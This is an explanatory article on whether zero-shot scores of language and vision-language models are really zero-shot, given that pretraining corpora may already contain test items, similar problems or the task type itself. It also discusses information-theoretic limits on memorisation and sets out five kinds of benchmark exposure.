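# Pretraining data as hidden information leakage in zero-shot evaluation of language and vision-language models

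## What zero-shot evaluation is and what pretraining supplies

Zero-shot evaluation tests a machine-learning model on a task without first giving it worked examples of that task. To test whether a language model can translate English into French, a tester gives it an instruction and an English phrase, then marks the output. To test whether an image model can tell bird species apart, the tester supplies the species names but no labelled photographs. The models tested this way have already learned from a large part of the public web. This affects how to interpret their scores, although researchers often take a good score as a sign of general ability because nobody fitted the model to the task beforehand.

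### Pretraining and post-training

A neural network is a large formula whose output depends on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts in small steps. A language model is a network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper on OpenAI's model GPT-2, write the probability of a whole text x, with tokens s₁ to sₙ, as a product of such predictions:

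p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The developer runs the model over a pretraining corpus, a very large collection of text, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next tokens more probable. The corpus contains examples of many tasks, though nobody labels them. GPT-2's corpus, WebText, held about 8 million documents that Reddit users had linked to, and Radford and colleagues print passages from it in which a writer quotes a French sentence and then gives the English. A model that predicts such passages well has, to some extent, learned to translate. The developers had filtered out non-English pages, and a language detector found only about 10 MB of French in the 40 GB corpus. GPT-2 still scored 11.5 on French-to-English translation using BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. This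 was well below the 33.5 of the best system trained without translated pairs, but better than several earlier systems of that kind.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained the next model in the series, GPT-3, on 300 billion tokens from a broader range of sources. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, an archive of the web, made up 60% of the mixture, an enlarged WebText 22%, two collections of books 16%, and English Wikipedia 3%. The smaller sources had more weight than their size would suggest, because training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the Common Crawl pages.

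Post-training is the later training that turns a text predictor into a model that follows requests. One form is instruction tuning. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote 62 existing datasets as written instructions with answers and trained a pretrained model on them. Current recipes have more steps. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI that are first pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. "Midtraining" on a further 100 billion tokens then strengthens mathematics, code and question answering, and a shorter stage adapts the models to long documents. Post-training comes next, using example answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, then rewards for answers that a program can check.

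The stages differ greatly in size. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's post-training data at about 45 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the pretraining data. The stages also overlap in content, since the Olmo team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining data.

### Published and unpublished corpora

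Olmo 3's developers released the training data from every stage, along with the code and intermediate versions of the model, so anyone can search the data for a given test question. Open-data models like this are far less common than models released only as weights, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3, which outsiders can run but whose training data they cannot search.

Many leading models come with neither. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* gives the size of the text corpus only as "More than 10 trillion tokens", the top band on the form, and describes its contents in general terms, including public web content, data from partners, synthetic data and source code. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* similarly lists public internet data, third-party data, and material that users, trainers and researchers provide. These descriptions are too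 general to show whether a particular benchmark is in the corpus.

AI developers seem to be growing more secretive about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of these developers, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that companies disclose least about training data and computing power. The index added new indicators and companies in 2025, which may account for part of the fall but less easily explains why companies disclose least about those two topics.

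### A zero-shot test of a language model

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models on the same task. The prompt is the text the tester gives the model for each item. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reproduces the example GPT-3's developers used to explain their tests. The zero-shot prompt has "Translate English to French:" on the first line and "cheese =>" on the second. The model assigns probabilities to the tokens that could follow, a search procedure assembles a likely continuation, and the scoring program compares it with a reference translation, here *fromage*. The tester repeats this for every item and averages the scores. A one-shot prompt adds one solved case, "sea otter => loutre de mer", above the line to complete, and a few-shot prompt adds several. The model's weights stay the same in all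 three cases, whereas fine-tuning changes them by training on thousands of labelled examples of the task.

For multiple-choice items, the program appends each option to the question and computes how probable the model considers it, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Suppose the first option is a single token with probability 0.20, and the second is three tokens with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The second option's probability is the product, 0.06, so the program would choose the first, partly because it is shorter. Brown and colleagues therefore compared probability per token on most benchmarks. By that measure the second option averages about 0.39 (the cube root of 0.06), so the program chooses it instead. On three benchmarks, they instead divided each option's probability by its probability after a bare "Answer:", because this gave better results on labelled development data.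 Labelled examples can therefore influence a zero-shot test even when none of them appears in the prompt.

GPT-3's results on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, give an idea of how much of a score pretraining can supply. Without documents to consult, the model answered 64.3% of the questions correctly with no examples in the prompt, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. T5-11B, a smaller model fine-tuned for such questions, answered 50.1% correctly. A zero-shot prompt contains a question but no facts that would answer it, so the facts behind GPT-3's 64.3% must have come from its weights, which were trained on the pretraining corpus.

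### A zero-shot test of CLIP

CLIP is a vision-language model, which learns from images and text together. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). They searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 queries, and took up to 20,000 pairs per query. OpenAI released the code and the weights but not the pairs.

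The model has two halves. An image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, a long list of numbers that one can think of as an arrow in a space of many dimensions, and a text encoder does the same for a piece of text. Training used batches of 32,768 pairs. Within each batch it pushed the embeddings of an image and its own text towards the same direction, and those of mismatched images and texts apart. The measure of agreement is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

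cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

To classify a photograph, the tester reuses this matching ability. Say that the photograph shows a flamingo and the benchmark has three classes: flamingo, heron and crane. The tester puts each name into a sentence such as "A photo of a flamingo." The text encoder embeds the three sentences, the image encoder embeds the photograph, and the program takes the cosine similarity s between the photograph and each sentence. It then multiplies the similarities by a factor that CLIP learned in training, with a ceiling of 100, and applies a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

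pᵢ = exp(100 sᵢ) / [exp(100 s₁) + exp(100 s₂) + exp(100 s₃)]

With invented but plausible similarities, the sum comes out like this:

| Text | Cosine similarity | Times 100 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of a flamingo. | 0.27 | 27 | 95.2% |
| A photo of a heron. | 0.24 | 24 | 4.7% |
| A photo of a crane. | 0.20 | 20 | 0.1% |

The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, which here is flamingo. The multiplication makes the result look more confident but doesn't change the order of the classes. Without it, the same similarities would give 34%, 33% and 32%. The procedure always picks a name on the list, however badly they all fit, because it has no way to return "none of these".

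On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy this way, compared with 11.5% for the earlier attempt that its developers used as their reference point. CLIP matched the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures. CLIP's developers needed none of those pictures, but their search queries included every entry of WordNet, the lexical database from which ImageNet takes its classes.

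The wording of the text mattered too. Using the sentence "A photo of a …" instead of the bare class name added 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 such sentences added another 3.5. Part of the reason is that a bare name can be ambiguous. ImageNet, for example, has one "crane" class for the bird and another for the machine. Radford and colleagues also point out that single words rarely accompany images in the pretraining data, so using sentences made the test more like the data CLIP was trained on.

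### How the term changed its meaning

The idea is older than any of these models. Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio (2008), in *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks*, imagined an agent that receives a specification of a problem and attempts it "with very few or even zero examples". Their experiments covered character recognition and drug discovery. A year later, Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues (2009), in *Zero-shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*, used the current name and defined it. A classifier maps inputs X to labels Y, and in zero-shot learning it must predict "novel values of Y that were omitted from the training set". Facebook's *What is zero-shot learning*, an explainer for general readers, uses the same strict definition. In its example, a system has to recognise a flamingo after training on many birds but no flamingos.

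In *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) used descriptions to let a system name classes of which it had no examples. They collected over 30,000 pictures of animals in 50 classes, together with a table of how strongly people associate each class with 85 attributes. The system learns to detect attributes from pictures of some animals, and can then identify a new animal by its row in the table. The training and test classes had to be "disjoint", but the system could learn the attributes beforehand, even from unrelated collections of images. Because the researchers had chosen the training classes themselves, they could confirm that a test class was new by comparing the lists of training and test classes.

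With GPT-2, "zero-shot" became a condition on how a model is tested rather than on its training data. Radford and colleagues describe their zero-shot setting as "without any parameter or architecture modification", which rules out only fine-tuning. Their translation prompts included pairs of English and French sentences, and their prompts for factual questions included sample questions with answers. A year later, Brown and colleagues called the term "potentially ambiguous", because a model that gets demonstrations in its prompt is not working from zero examples. They kept "zero-shot" for prompts with an instruction and no demonstrations, which is still what most people who work with language models mean by it. In the same footnote, they left open whether a model tested this way learns the task on the spot or recognises a pattern from training.

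Radford and colleagues, in the CLIP paper, note that "zero-shot" in computer vision usually refers to unseen categories of object. They chose to use it "in a broader sense and study generalization to unseen datasets", as a stand-in for the unseen tasks of Larochelle and colleagues. They acknowledged that the stand-in is rough, since some popular image datasets correspond to no clear task. On those datasets, they write, a zero-shot score measures robustness to a change in the kind of image more than the ability to learn a new task. They also doubted the value of zero-shot tests on hard tasks with which the learner has no prior experience, such as finding tumours in lymph node tissue, although by the standard of 2009 the term applies only when the learner has no such experience.

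Other definitions from the same year only partly restrict what the model may have trained on. Hendricks, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupling the Role of Data, Attention, and Losses in Multimodal Transformers*, require evaluation data from "a dataset unseen during pretraining", which still allows pretraining on a different dataset with nearly the same pictures and captions. Wei and colleagues are stricter about the task. They grouped their datasets into twelve clusters by task type and counted a dataset as unseen only if instruction tuning had included nothing from its cluster. To test inference between sentences, for instance, they left every inference dataset out of instruction tuning. The rule did not cover pretraining, in which the model had already trained on 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia.

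The older sense of "zero-shot" is still used alongside the newer ones, sometimes in the same sentence. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a textbook that students wrote in a university seminar, says that zero-shot methods such as CLIP's classify "new and unseen data" without fine-tuning. CLIP does work without fine-tuning, but nobody can check directly whether the data are new to it without access to the 400 million image-text pairs it was trained on.

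A zero-shot prompt contains no examples of the task, but the task may have appeared many times in the model's training data. Reading the prompt is enough to confirm that it has no examples, while confirming that a task is new to the model requires knowledge of the training corpus. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a model that translates without example translations by drawing on "extensive exposure to different tasks during training". Brown and colleagues likewise thought that GPT-3 must have learned translation in pretraining. They judged that unscrambling words or using invented ones was more likely to be new to it, and they also tested it on those tasks with examples in the prompt. A few-shot prompt can therefore pose a task that was absent from training.

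## The argument that a pretrained model brings its corpus into development

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), a textbook from a course at the University of Tübingen, treats pretraining as a possible case of information leakage, a fault that researchers already look for in other kinds of test. Its passage on pretraining is short and relies on definitions and a description of model-building from earlier in the chapter.

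### Development as a closed system

The textbook divides the life of a machine-learning system into two stages. In development, people train the model and make design choices with limited resources. In deployment, the finished model is used in the real world. A setting specifies the resources available in development and the environment in which the model will be deployed. Resources include datasets, labels, tools, knowledge and inductive bias, meaning the assumptions in a model's design that make it favour some solutions over others. Information leakage happens when "information intended exclusively for the deployment stage" becomes available during development.

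Mucsányi and colleagues compare development to a closed thermodynamic system, to which nobody adds matter. Their system has four parts: the dataset, its annotation, the inductive bias, and knowledge such as the expertise of people who have trained many networks. Developers can destroy information, for instance by replacing measurements with their average, but they can't create any. Unless information comes in from outside, the best performance achievable on new data stays the same. If a method seems to do better than its declared resources allow, it is natural to suspect that it also used an undeclared one.

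The textbook's main example is domain generalisation, in which a model trains on several kinds of image and is tested on another kind. The PACS dataset has photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes of object, so developers can train on the first three and test on sketches. Information about the sketches leaks if the developers train on unlabelled sketches, tune the model's settings on labelled ones, choose the settings after looking at some sketches, or pick the settings that raise their published score on sketches. The resulting model may be very good at recognising sketches, but the developers can't claim that it learned to do so from photos, paintings and cartoons alone.

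The same applies to pretraining. A developer who starts from a pretrained model introduces, in the textbook's words, "not just a single model but the entire pretraining dataset", along with the expertise of the people who built it. Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that this makes it hard to call anything zero-shot learning.

### The argument step by step

As a list of premises, the argument looks like this:

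1. Zero-shot learning requires that development hold no information about the deployment task.
2. Everything that people use to build the model is a development resource.
3. A developer who starts from a pretrained model therefore brings its pretraining corpus into development.
4. The corpus is too large for anyone to know that it contains nothing about the task.
5. The label "zero-shot" is therefore unwarranted.

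"Unwarranted" could mean that the test is not zero-shot, because development included information about the task, or only that nobody knows whether it is zero-shot. Mucsányi and colleagues make the first claim about pretraining on ImageNet, after which, for certain classes, "we do not have true zero-shot learning at all". They make the second about large language models, writing that we "can never be sure" that such a model has not seen a given task.

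The premises support only the weaker claim, because premise 4 is about what people know of the corpus. The stronger claim needs evidence that a particular corpus contains a particular task. For ImageNet, anyone can check whether a supposedly new class is on the list of class names. For a language model with an unpublished corpus, that kind of evidence is much harder to get. (The textbook also suggests that leakage may not matter to people who only want a system that works, such as a face recogniser that has already seen everybody, but this doesn't affect whether the label is correct.)

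Not knowing is a problem in itself. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, consider an economist who uses a language model to predict outcomes from texts and wants to know how accurate it would be on texts in general. Let q be the probability that a given text was in the training data, and q′ the same probability once we learn that the economist chose that text for the test. The bias in the measured accuracy depends on the quantity

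q′ / q − 1

If the economist's choice is independent of the training data, q′ equals q and the quantity is zero. If the choice raises the probability from 20% to 60%, the quantity is 2, and the test overstates the model's accuracy to the extent that the model does better on texts it has trained on. Ludwig and colleagues liken this to omitted-variable bias, in which an analyst attributes the effect of an omitted factor to one that was included. Benchmark writers and model developers draw on many of the same public sources, so the error in benchmarks probably tends to overstate the model's accuracy.

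They also found direct evidence of leakage. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions of bills in the US Congress, and it completed 344 exactly. This supports the stronger claim for those 344 texts, and the true number of leaked texts is probably higher, since a model can benefit from a text it can't reproduce. The completions are better evidence than the model's 91.2% accuracy at predicting whether a bill would pass the House. Only 7.4% of the bills passed, so answering "no" every time would have scored 92.6%.

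Premise 4 is too sweeping for individual texts, because a tester can search for them in an open corpus such as Olmo 3's. Ludwig and colleagues also point out that a document cannot have been in a model's training data if it appeared after the developers had fixed and published the weights. But a new document can still pose a familiar task. A story published tomorrow could come with reading-comprehension questions of a kind the model has practised thousands of times. Premise 4 is more plausible for tasks, because a task has no fixed wording to search for.

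### Engineers' knowledge as a resource

Premise 2 covers people as well as data. Mucsányi and colleagues write that engineers "are also resources", because those with better intuition can train a better model in less time. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes system-centric generalisation, the ability to handle situations that the system itself has not met, from developer-aware generalisation, which requires that the developer has not met them either. If an engineer studies a set of pictures and writes fixed rules for classifying them, all the pictures are new to the program by the system-centric measure, because it has learned from none of them. By the developer-aware measure, only pictures outside the engineer's set are new, because the engineer used the others to write the rules.

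Engineers' knowledge of benchmarks can enter pretraining through their choice of data. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) describes several ways in which developers use this knowledge. Some put instruction data or question-answering templates into the pretraining corpus. The developers of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 chose their data mixtures by training on different versions and comparing the benchmark results. Their corpora could therefore reflect a benchmark without containing any of its items, and a search for test items would not detect this.

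So premise 2 seems right, and it makes premise 1 harder to satisfy because a search of the corpus covers only part of what went into development.

### How much of the corpus reaches the model

Premise 3 treats having the model as equivalent to having its corpus, but the developer has only the weights, which are a much smaller summary of the corpus. Information theory can put a limit on how much information the weights contain.

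The mutual information between a task T and a corpus C is the amount by which knowing the corpus reduces uncertainty about the task:

I(T; C) = H(T) − H(T | C)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the task in bits, and H(T | C) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the corpus. If the task is to sort words by a secret rule, and eight rules are equally likely, the uncertainty is 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. If the corpus narrows the eight rules to two, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the corpus carries 2 bits of information about the task.

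Training turns the corpus into weights W, and the model uses the weights to produce an answer A. This makes a chain, T → C → W → A. The data processing inequality is a theorem about chains like this one. It states that no step can add information about what stands at the start:

I(T; A) ≤ I(T; W) ≤ I(T; C)

In the example, the weights can carry at most 2 bits about the rule, and the model's answers can't carry more than the weights do. If the corpus had carried no information about the rule, the model could only have guessed, with a one in eight chance of being right.

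The chain depends on two assumptions. The first is that the prompt adds no information. An instruction that states the rule supplies all 3 bits at test time, which is allowed because this happens in deployment. The second is that information about the task reaches the weights only through the corpus. It can also reach them through engineers' choices, so strictly speaking the upper limit is the corpus together with everything else in development.

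The inequality gives only an upper bound. If development held no information about the task, the weights hold none either, but they may also hold little when the corpus was full of it, because training may have lost the rest. Premise 3 should therefore say that a developer brings in at most the corpus.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a model can keep. They trained small GPT-style models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn. If such a model makes the strings shorter to write down, it can only be because it has memorised something about them. The amount that the models memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (a parameter is one of the model's weights). For a model with 7 billion parameters, that gives

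7 × 10⁹ × 3.6 = 25.2 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 3.15 GB

Olmo 3's corpus has 5.9 trillion tokens. At 4 bytes per token, a common rule of thumb for English, the plain text would fill 23.6 TB, about 7,500 times the model's capacity. That ratio overstates the gap because ordinary text is repetitive and compresses well, but even if compressed to 4 bits per token, the corpus would fill 2.95 TB, more than 900 times the capacity. Spread evenly over the corpus, the model's capacity comes to 1 bit for every 234 tokens.

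The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter depends on the experiment. Morris and colleagues took it from models of at most 20 million parameters, so applying it to a model with 7 billion parameters is a large extrapolation. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated 2 bits per parameter from models trained on invented facts about people. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes these estimates as a range of 2 to 4 bits. A later experiment with random data, in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), gave only 0.785 bits per parameter. Regardless of the experiment, a model that uses 16 bits for each parameter can't hold more than 16 bits per parameter.

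| Source of the figure | Bits per parameter | Capacity at 7 billion parameters | Plain-text corpus is larger by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.785 | 0.69 GB | 34,000 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 1.75 GB | 13,500 |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 3.15 GB | 7,500 |
| Size of the weights at 16 bits each | 16 | 14 GB | 1,700 |

On any of these figures, training loses most of the corpus, but the small size of tests limits how much this weakens the argument. The answer to a four-option question takes 2 bits, so the answers to 10,000 such questions take 20,000 bits, less than a millionth of the model's capacity of 25.2 billion bits. With another 100 bits per question for recognising it, the whole benchmark would take up about 0.004% of that capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits, the capacity of a 7-billion-parameter model on their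 lower figure, is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks.

A model may not store a fact even when it has the capacity to. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a model stored 2 bits per parameter only if each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit if each appeared 100 times. When they added seven junk tokens for every useful one, the capacity for useful facts at 100 appearances fell by a factor of 20. A test item that appears once in a web crawl therefore probably leaves little trace, while one that many sites have copied may leave much more.

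Morris and colleagues likewise found that once the training data exceeded a model's capacity, the model kept less about individual passages and learned more general patterns. This is reassuring about memorised answers but less so about zero-shot claims, because the way to do a familiar kind of task is itself a general pattern, so training tends to preserve it.

### Information that computation makes usable

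The closed-system picture and the inequality share a weakness. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the rule against creating information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Their main example is AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules and self-play, without human games, and became better than any human player. Since the rules already determine which moves are best, an observer with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from AlphaZero's weights. But the weights contain a great deal that real players can't work out from the rules alone.

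They also trained language models to predict the output of cellular automata, rows of cells that change step by step according to a simple rule. With one rule, the model learned to predict the outcome almost at once. With another, the output looked random and the model made no progress. With a third, the model kept improving throughout training because the rule had produced structure that takes work to find. All three rules were about equally simple to write down, and generating the data took the same amount of computation for each.

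A model could therefore solve a task absent from its corpus by working from simpler material in the corpus, so success alone doesn't prove earlier exposure to the task. "Information about the task" is also an awkward standard because, under the theory, a corpus with the rules of chess contains everything there is to know about playing chess well, even if it contains no games.

### Does the strict standard rule out every task?

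Premise 1 has a similar difficulty with much simpler tasks. A model can follow an instruction such as "Sort these words by their last letter" only if it has learned English, what letters are and alphabetical order. It learns all of this from the corpus, and all of it helps with the task. If development may hold no information about the task, then no model that can follow the instruction meets that condition. Counting engineers' knowledge adds to the problem, since engineers also know how to sort words.

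Mucsányi and colleagues give another reason to doubt the strict reading. They cite the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that a learner with no inductive bias has no basis for choosing one rule over another for new data, even when the new data are of the same kind as the training data. Every model that generalises has therefore had some help from its developers.

A defender of premise 1 could accept all this and treat zero-shot learning as an ideal that no system reaches. The textbook comes close to this view when it calls generalising to new domains "an impossible problem", because the domains have to stay unseen but researchers need to measure performance on them. But a label that fits no system is not much use, because it couldn't distinguish a model that has practised translation thousands of times from one that has read French and English but never a translation.

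The textbook's definition of leakage offers a better answer, because it says that information leaks only if it was meant for deployment alone. Whoever defines the setting decides what to reserve for deployment. Lampert and colleagues, for instance, reserved the pictures of their test animals but not the animals' attributes. The first premise then becomes that *development must include none of the information that the setting reserves for deployment*. A tester could allow knowledge of English and the alphabet but reserve worked examples of the task.

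With this change the argument holds, but its conclusion depends on what the tester has reserved. Exposure comes in degrees, so a model can be zero-shot with respect to the test items but not the type of task. A claim that a score is "zero-shot" is therefore incomplete unless the tester says what was reserved.

### Why undeclared resources make comparisons unfair

Suppose two teams report scores on the same zero-shot benchmark, and one team's corpus includes a large collection of similar exam questions. Any difference between the scores then reflects both the quality of the methods and the content of the corpora. Mucsányi and colleagues advise researchers to list the exact ingredients of each method, including the hidden ones, and to compare only methods with the same ingredients. They consider this more reliable than going by the name a paper gives its setting.

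Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. With the same amount of pretraining computation, models released after November 2023 outscored older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and no significant difference remained between the two groups.

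After the extra training, the likelier explanation for the newer models' lead was that they had already practised these types of task, rather than that developers had found better ways to use computation. When the researchers fine-tuned only the older models, the tuned versions outperformed the untuned ones by a margin similar to the newer models' original lead. The prompts in these tests included five worked examples, so the problem isn't confined to zero-shot evaluation.

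Tuning on the test set is a different fault, in which someone uses test results to make design choices. Mucsányi and colleagues give a published example from work on PACS. *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization* compared several ways of dropping features during training, whose average accuracy ranged from 81.05% to 82.91%, against 79.94% without dropping any. It chose between them by accuracy on the domains that the model was not supposed to know about.

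Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, examined both faults. To study tuning, they chose a model's settings by its score on the test domain, which raised average accuracy by between 0.07 and 1.26 points. To study pretraining, they took a network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs and adapted it to new training images by fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole network, and by linear probing, which adjusts only the last layer and so relies more on the pretraining and less on the new images.

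On OfficeHome, a set of pictures of everyday objects in four styles, linear probing averaged 67.9% and fine-tuning 65.5%, so the method that made less use of the declared training data did better. On the sketches in PACS, which look very unlike ImageNet's photographs, fine-tuning did better, with 77.1% against 45.9% for linear probing.

Yu and colleagues read this as a sign that information about the test domains had leaked through the pretrained weights. That is plausible, since linear probing tended to do relatively better where the test images resembled ImageNet. But fine-tuning may also have damaged generally useful features, which would produce some of the same pattern. Switching to pretraining without labels lowered the fine-tuned score on OfficeHome from 65.5% to 57.3%, a much larger change than tuning on the test domain produced. However, the two effects were measured on different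 datasets, and some of the drop must reflect weaker features rather than less leakage.

The two faults also need different remedies. Test-set tuning depends on people looking at results, so they can reduce it by looking less often. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest using the test set about once per paper. This doesn't help with pretraining, because the model may have learned the information before anyone chose the benchmark, from web pages that nobody selected for that purpose. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard practice on the type of task as misconduct, and they recommend giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. Where suitable training data exist, this makes the comparison fairer, but the resulting scores are no longer zero-shot.

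## What it means for a task to have been seen

Calling a task "unseen" leaves unclear what the tester has held back for deployment. A corpus may lack a test question but contain the same question worded differently, or thousands of questions of the same type. Claims about exposure usually concern one of five things: the test item, a semantic duplicate of it, the task type or answer format, the concepts involved, or the domain or style.

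Two invented test items show how these differ. One is a multiple-choice question: "A ferry leaves at 14:50 and the crossing takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive?" The options are (A) 16:15, (B) 16:25, (C) 16:35 and (D) 16:45, and the answer is B. The other is a pencil sketch of a lighthouse, which a vision-language model has to label as a lighthouse, a windmill or a water tower.

| Exposure to | What the corpus contains: ferry question | What the corpus contains: lighthouse sketch | Claim it defeats |
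|---|---|---|---|
| The test item | The same question, with B marked as correct | The same sketch, captioned "lighthouse" | This item was new to the model |
| A semantic duplicate | "A film starts at 14:50 and runs for 95 minutes, so it ends at 16:25" | A redrawn copy of the sketch, captioned "old light tower" | The problem was new in any wording |
| The task type or format | Other questions about travel times, or other four-option questions | Other pictures with the name of the object | The model can do this kind of task without practice |
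| The concepts | Text about clock times, minutes and crossings | Photographs of lighthouses, with the word | The model can recognise a class absent from training |
| The domain or style | Other school exercises | Pencil sketches of other things | The model can handle an unfamiliar kind of text or image |

### The five kinds of exposure

A model has seen a test item only if its pretraining data contains an exact duplicate, meaning a copy that differs at most in formatting. If the correct answer appears next to that copy, the model may get the item right by recalling the answer.

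A training example can be a semantic duplicate of a test item without sharing any phrase with it. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) counts a training example as a semantic duplicate if "learning to solve it suffices to solve the test item". In the paper's example from MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks, the item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, so that [1, [2, 3]] becomes [1, 2, 3]. Olmo 3's training data contain a function that does the same thing with different names and a different method. The relation is not always symmetric. A training example that teaches how to flatten lists of any depth is a semantic duplicate of an item about lists two levels deep, but one that teaches a method for only two levels would not be enough for the general item.

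By this definition, a semantic duplicate can be older than the test. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes a private genomics benchmark whose writers drew on published case reports. A model trained on those reports may already have learned the answers, even though nobody leaked the questions.

A model has been exposed to a task type if its pretraining data contains solved examples of the same kind of task with different content. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, say that such examples make an evaluation "no longer zero or few-shot", even if every test item is new. A model can also learn the answer format, which is a separate skill. According to *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, a 7-billion-parameter model scored no better than chance on lettered multiple-choice questions for roughly its first 400 billion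 training tokens. During that time it already did better on the same questions when testers compared the probabilities it assigned to the text of each answer, so it had some of the knowledge before it could use the format.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found a similar gap between formats. Its model could complete sentences with facts after 70,000 training steps and answer multiple-choice questions after 99,000, but could judge whether statements were true only in the last stage of pretraining. Format can also change how models compare. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found signs that newer models had an unfair lead only after rewriting the items as lettered multiple-choice questions.

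In the older sense, a task is not zero-shot if the model has already been exposed to the concept. For an image model, exposure requires a corpus that connects the concept's name with its appearance. CLIP scores only 3% on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, when the classes have scientific names such as *Cristidiscoidea*. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) attributes this to the text encoder, which has no grounding for the names. That is probably only part of the reason, because accuracy rose only to 7.25% when the names were replaced with descriptive words chosen from a few pictures per class. However, the available words were poorly suited to species.

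Few people would claim that a language model answered the ferry question without any exposure to minutes or clock times. With images, researchers can deliberately remove a concept from the training data. *BioCLIP* (2023), which introduces a vision-language model for biology, held 400 rare species out of training and tested the model on them. Those species were new classes within a familiar domain, because the model had trained on photographs of other animals and plants.

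*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) defines a domain as a group of images with a common style, such as sketches or paintings. In text, the equivalent might be news reports or school exercises. Seeing the domain is a much weaker form of exposure than seeing a semantic duplicate. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on the texts most similar to a set of murder mysteries, its score on the mysteries barely changed. None of the training texts were duplicates of the mysteries.

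The same item can therefore be seen in one sense and unseen in another. If a corpus has many exercises about travel times but neither the ferry question nor a rewording of it, a tester can say that the model answered a new question, but not that it did a new kind of task. If another corpus has photographs of lighthouses and pencil sketches of dogs and chairs, a pencil sketch of a lighthouse is new only as a combination of a familiar concept and a familiar style. Kempf and colleagues call success on such combinations compositional generalisation, as distinct from domain generalisation. New combinations can still be difficult. Their models reached 28.1% on sketches of classes they had been trained on only in other styles, compared with 44.3% when the training data also included sketches of those classes.

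### When two tasks are the same task

The film in the table starts at 14:50 and lasts 95 minutes, like the ferry crossing. If it started at 9:20 and lasted 50 minutes, the method would be the same but the answer would be different. The example could then count as a semantic duplicate, because it shows the method, or only as practice at the same type of task. Which one it counts as depends on how detailed the description of a task is.

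This can be written down. Let g(x) be the description of an example x at some chosen level of detail. A test item t counts as seen if

g(x) = g(t) for at least one example x in the corpus

A coarser description h leaves out some of the detail in g. Any two examples that match under g also match under h, so everything that counts as seen under g also counts as seen under h, and other examples may count as seen under h too.

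Under the broadest definition of a task, every test of a language model is the task "continue this text", and every task has been seen because pretraining consists of nothing else. Under the narrowest, the task is "answer this question with exactly this wording and spacing", and a test question is new unless the pretraining data contains an exact copy. Both definitions are consistent, but neither helps anyone interpret a score.

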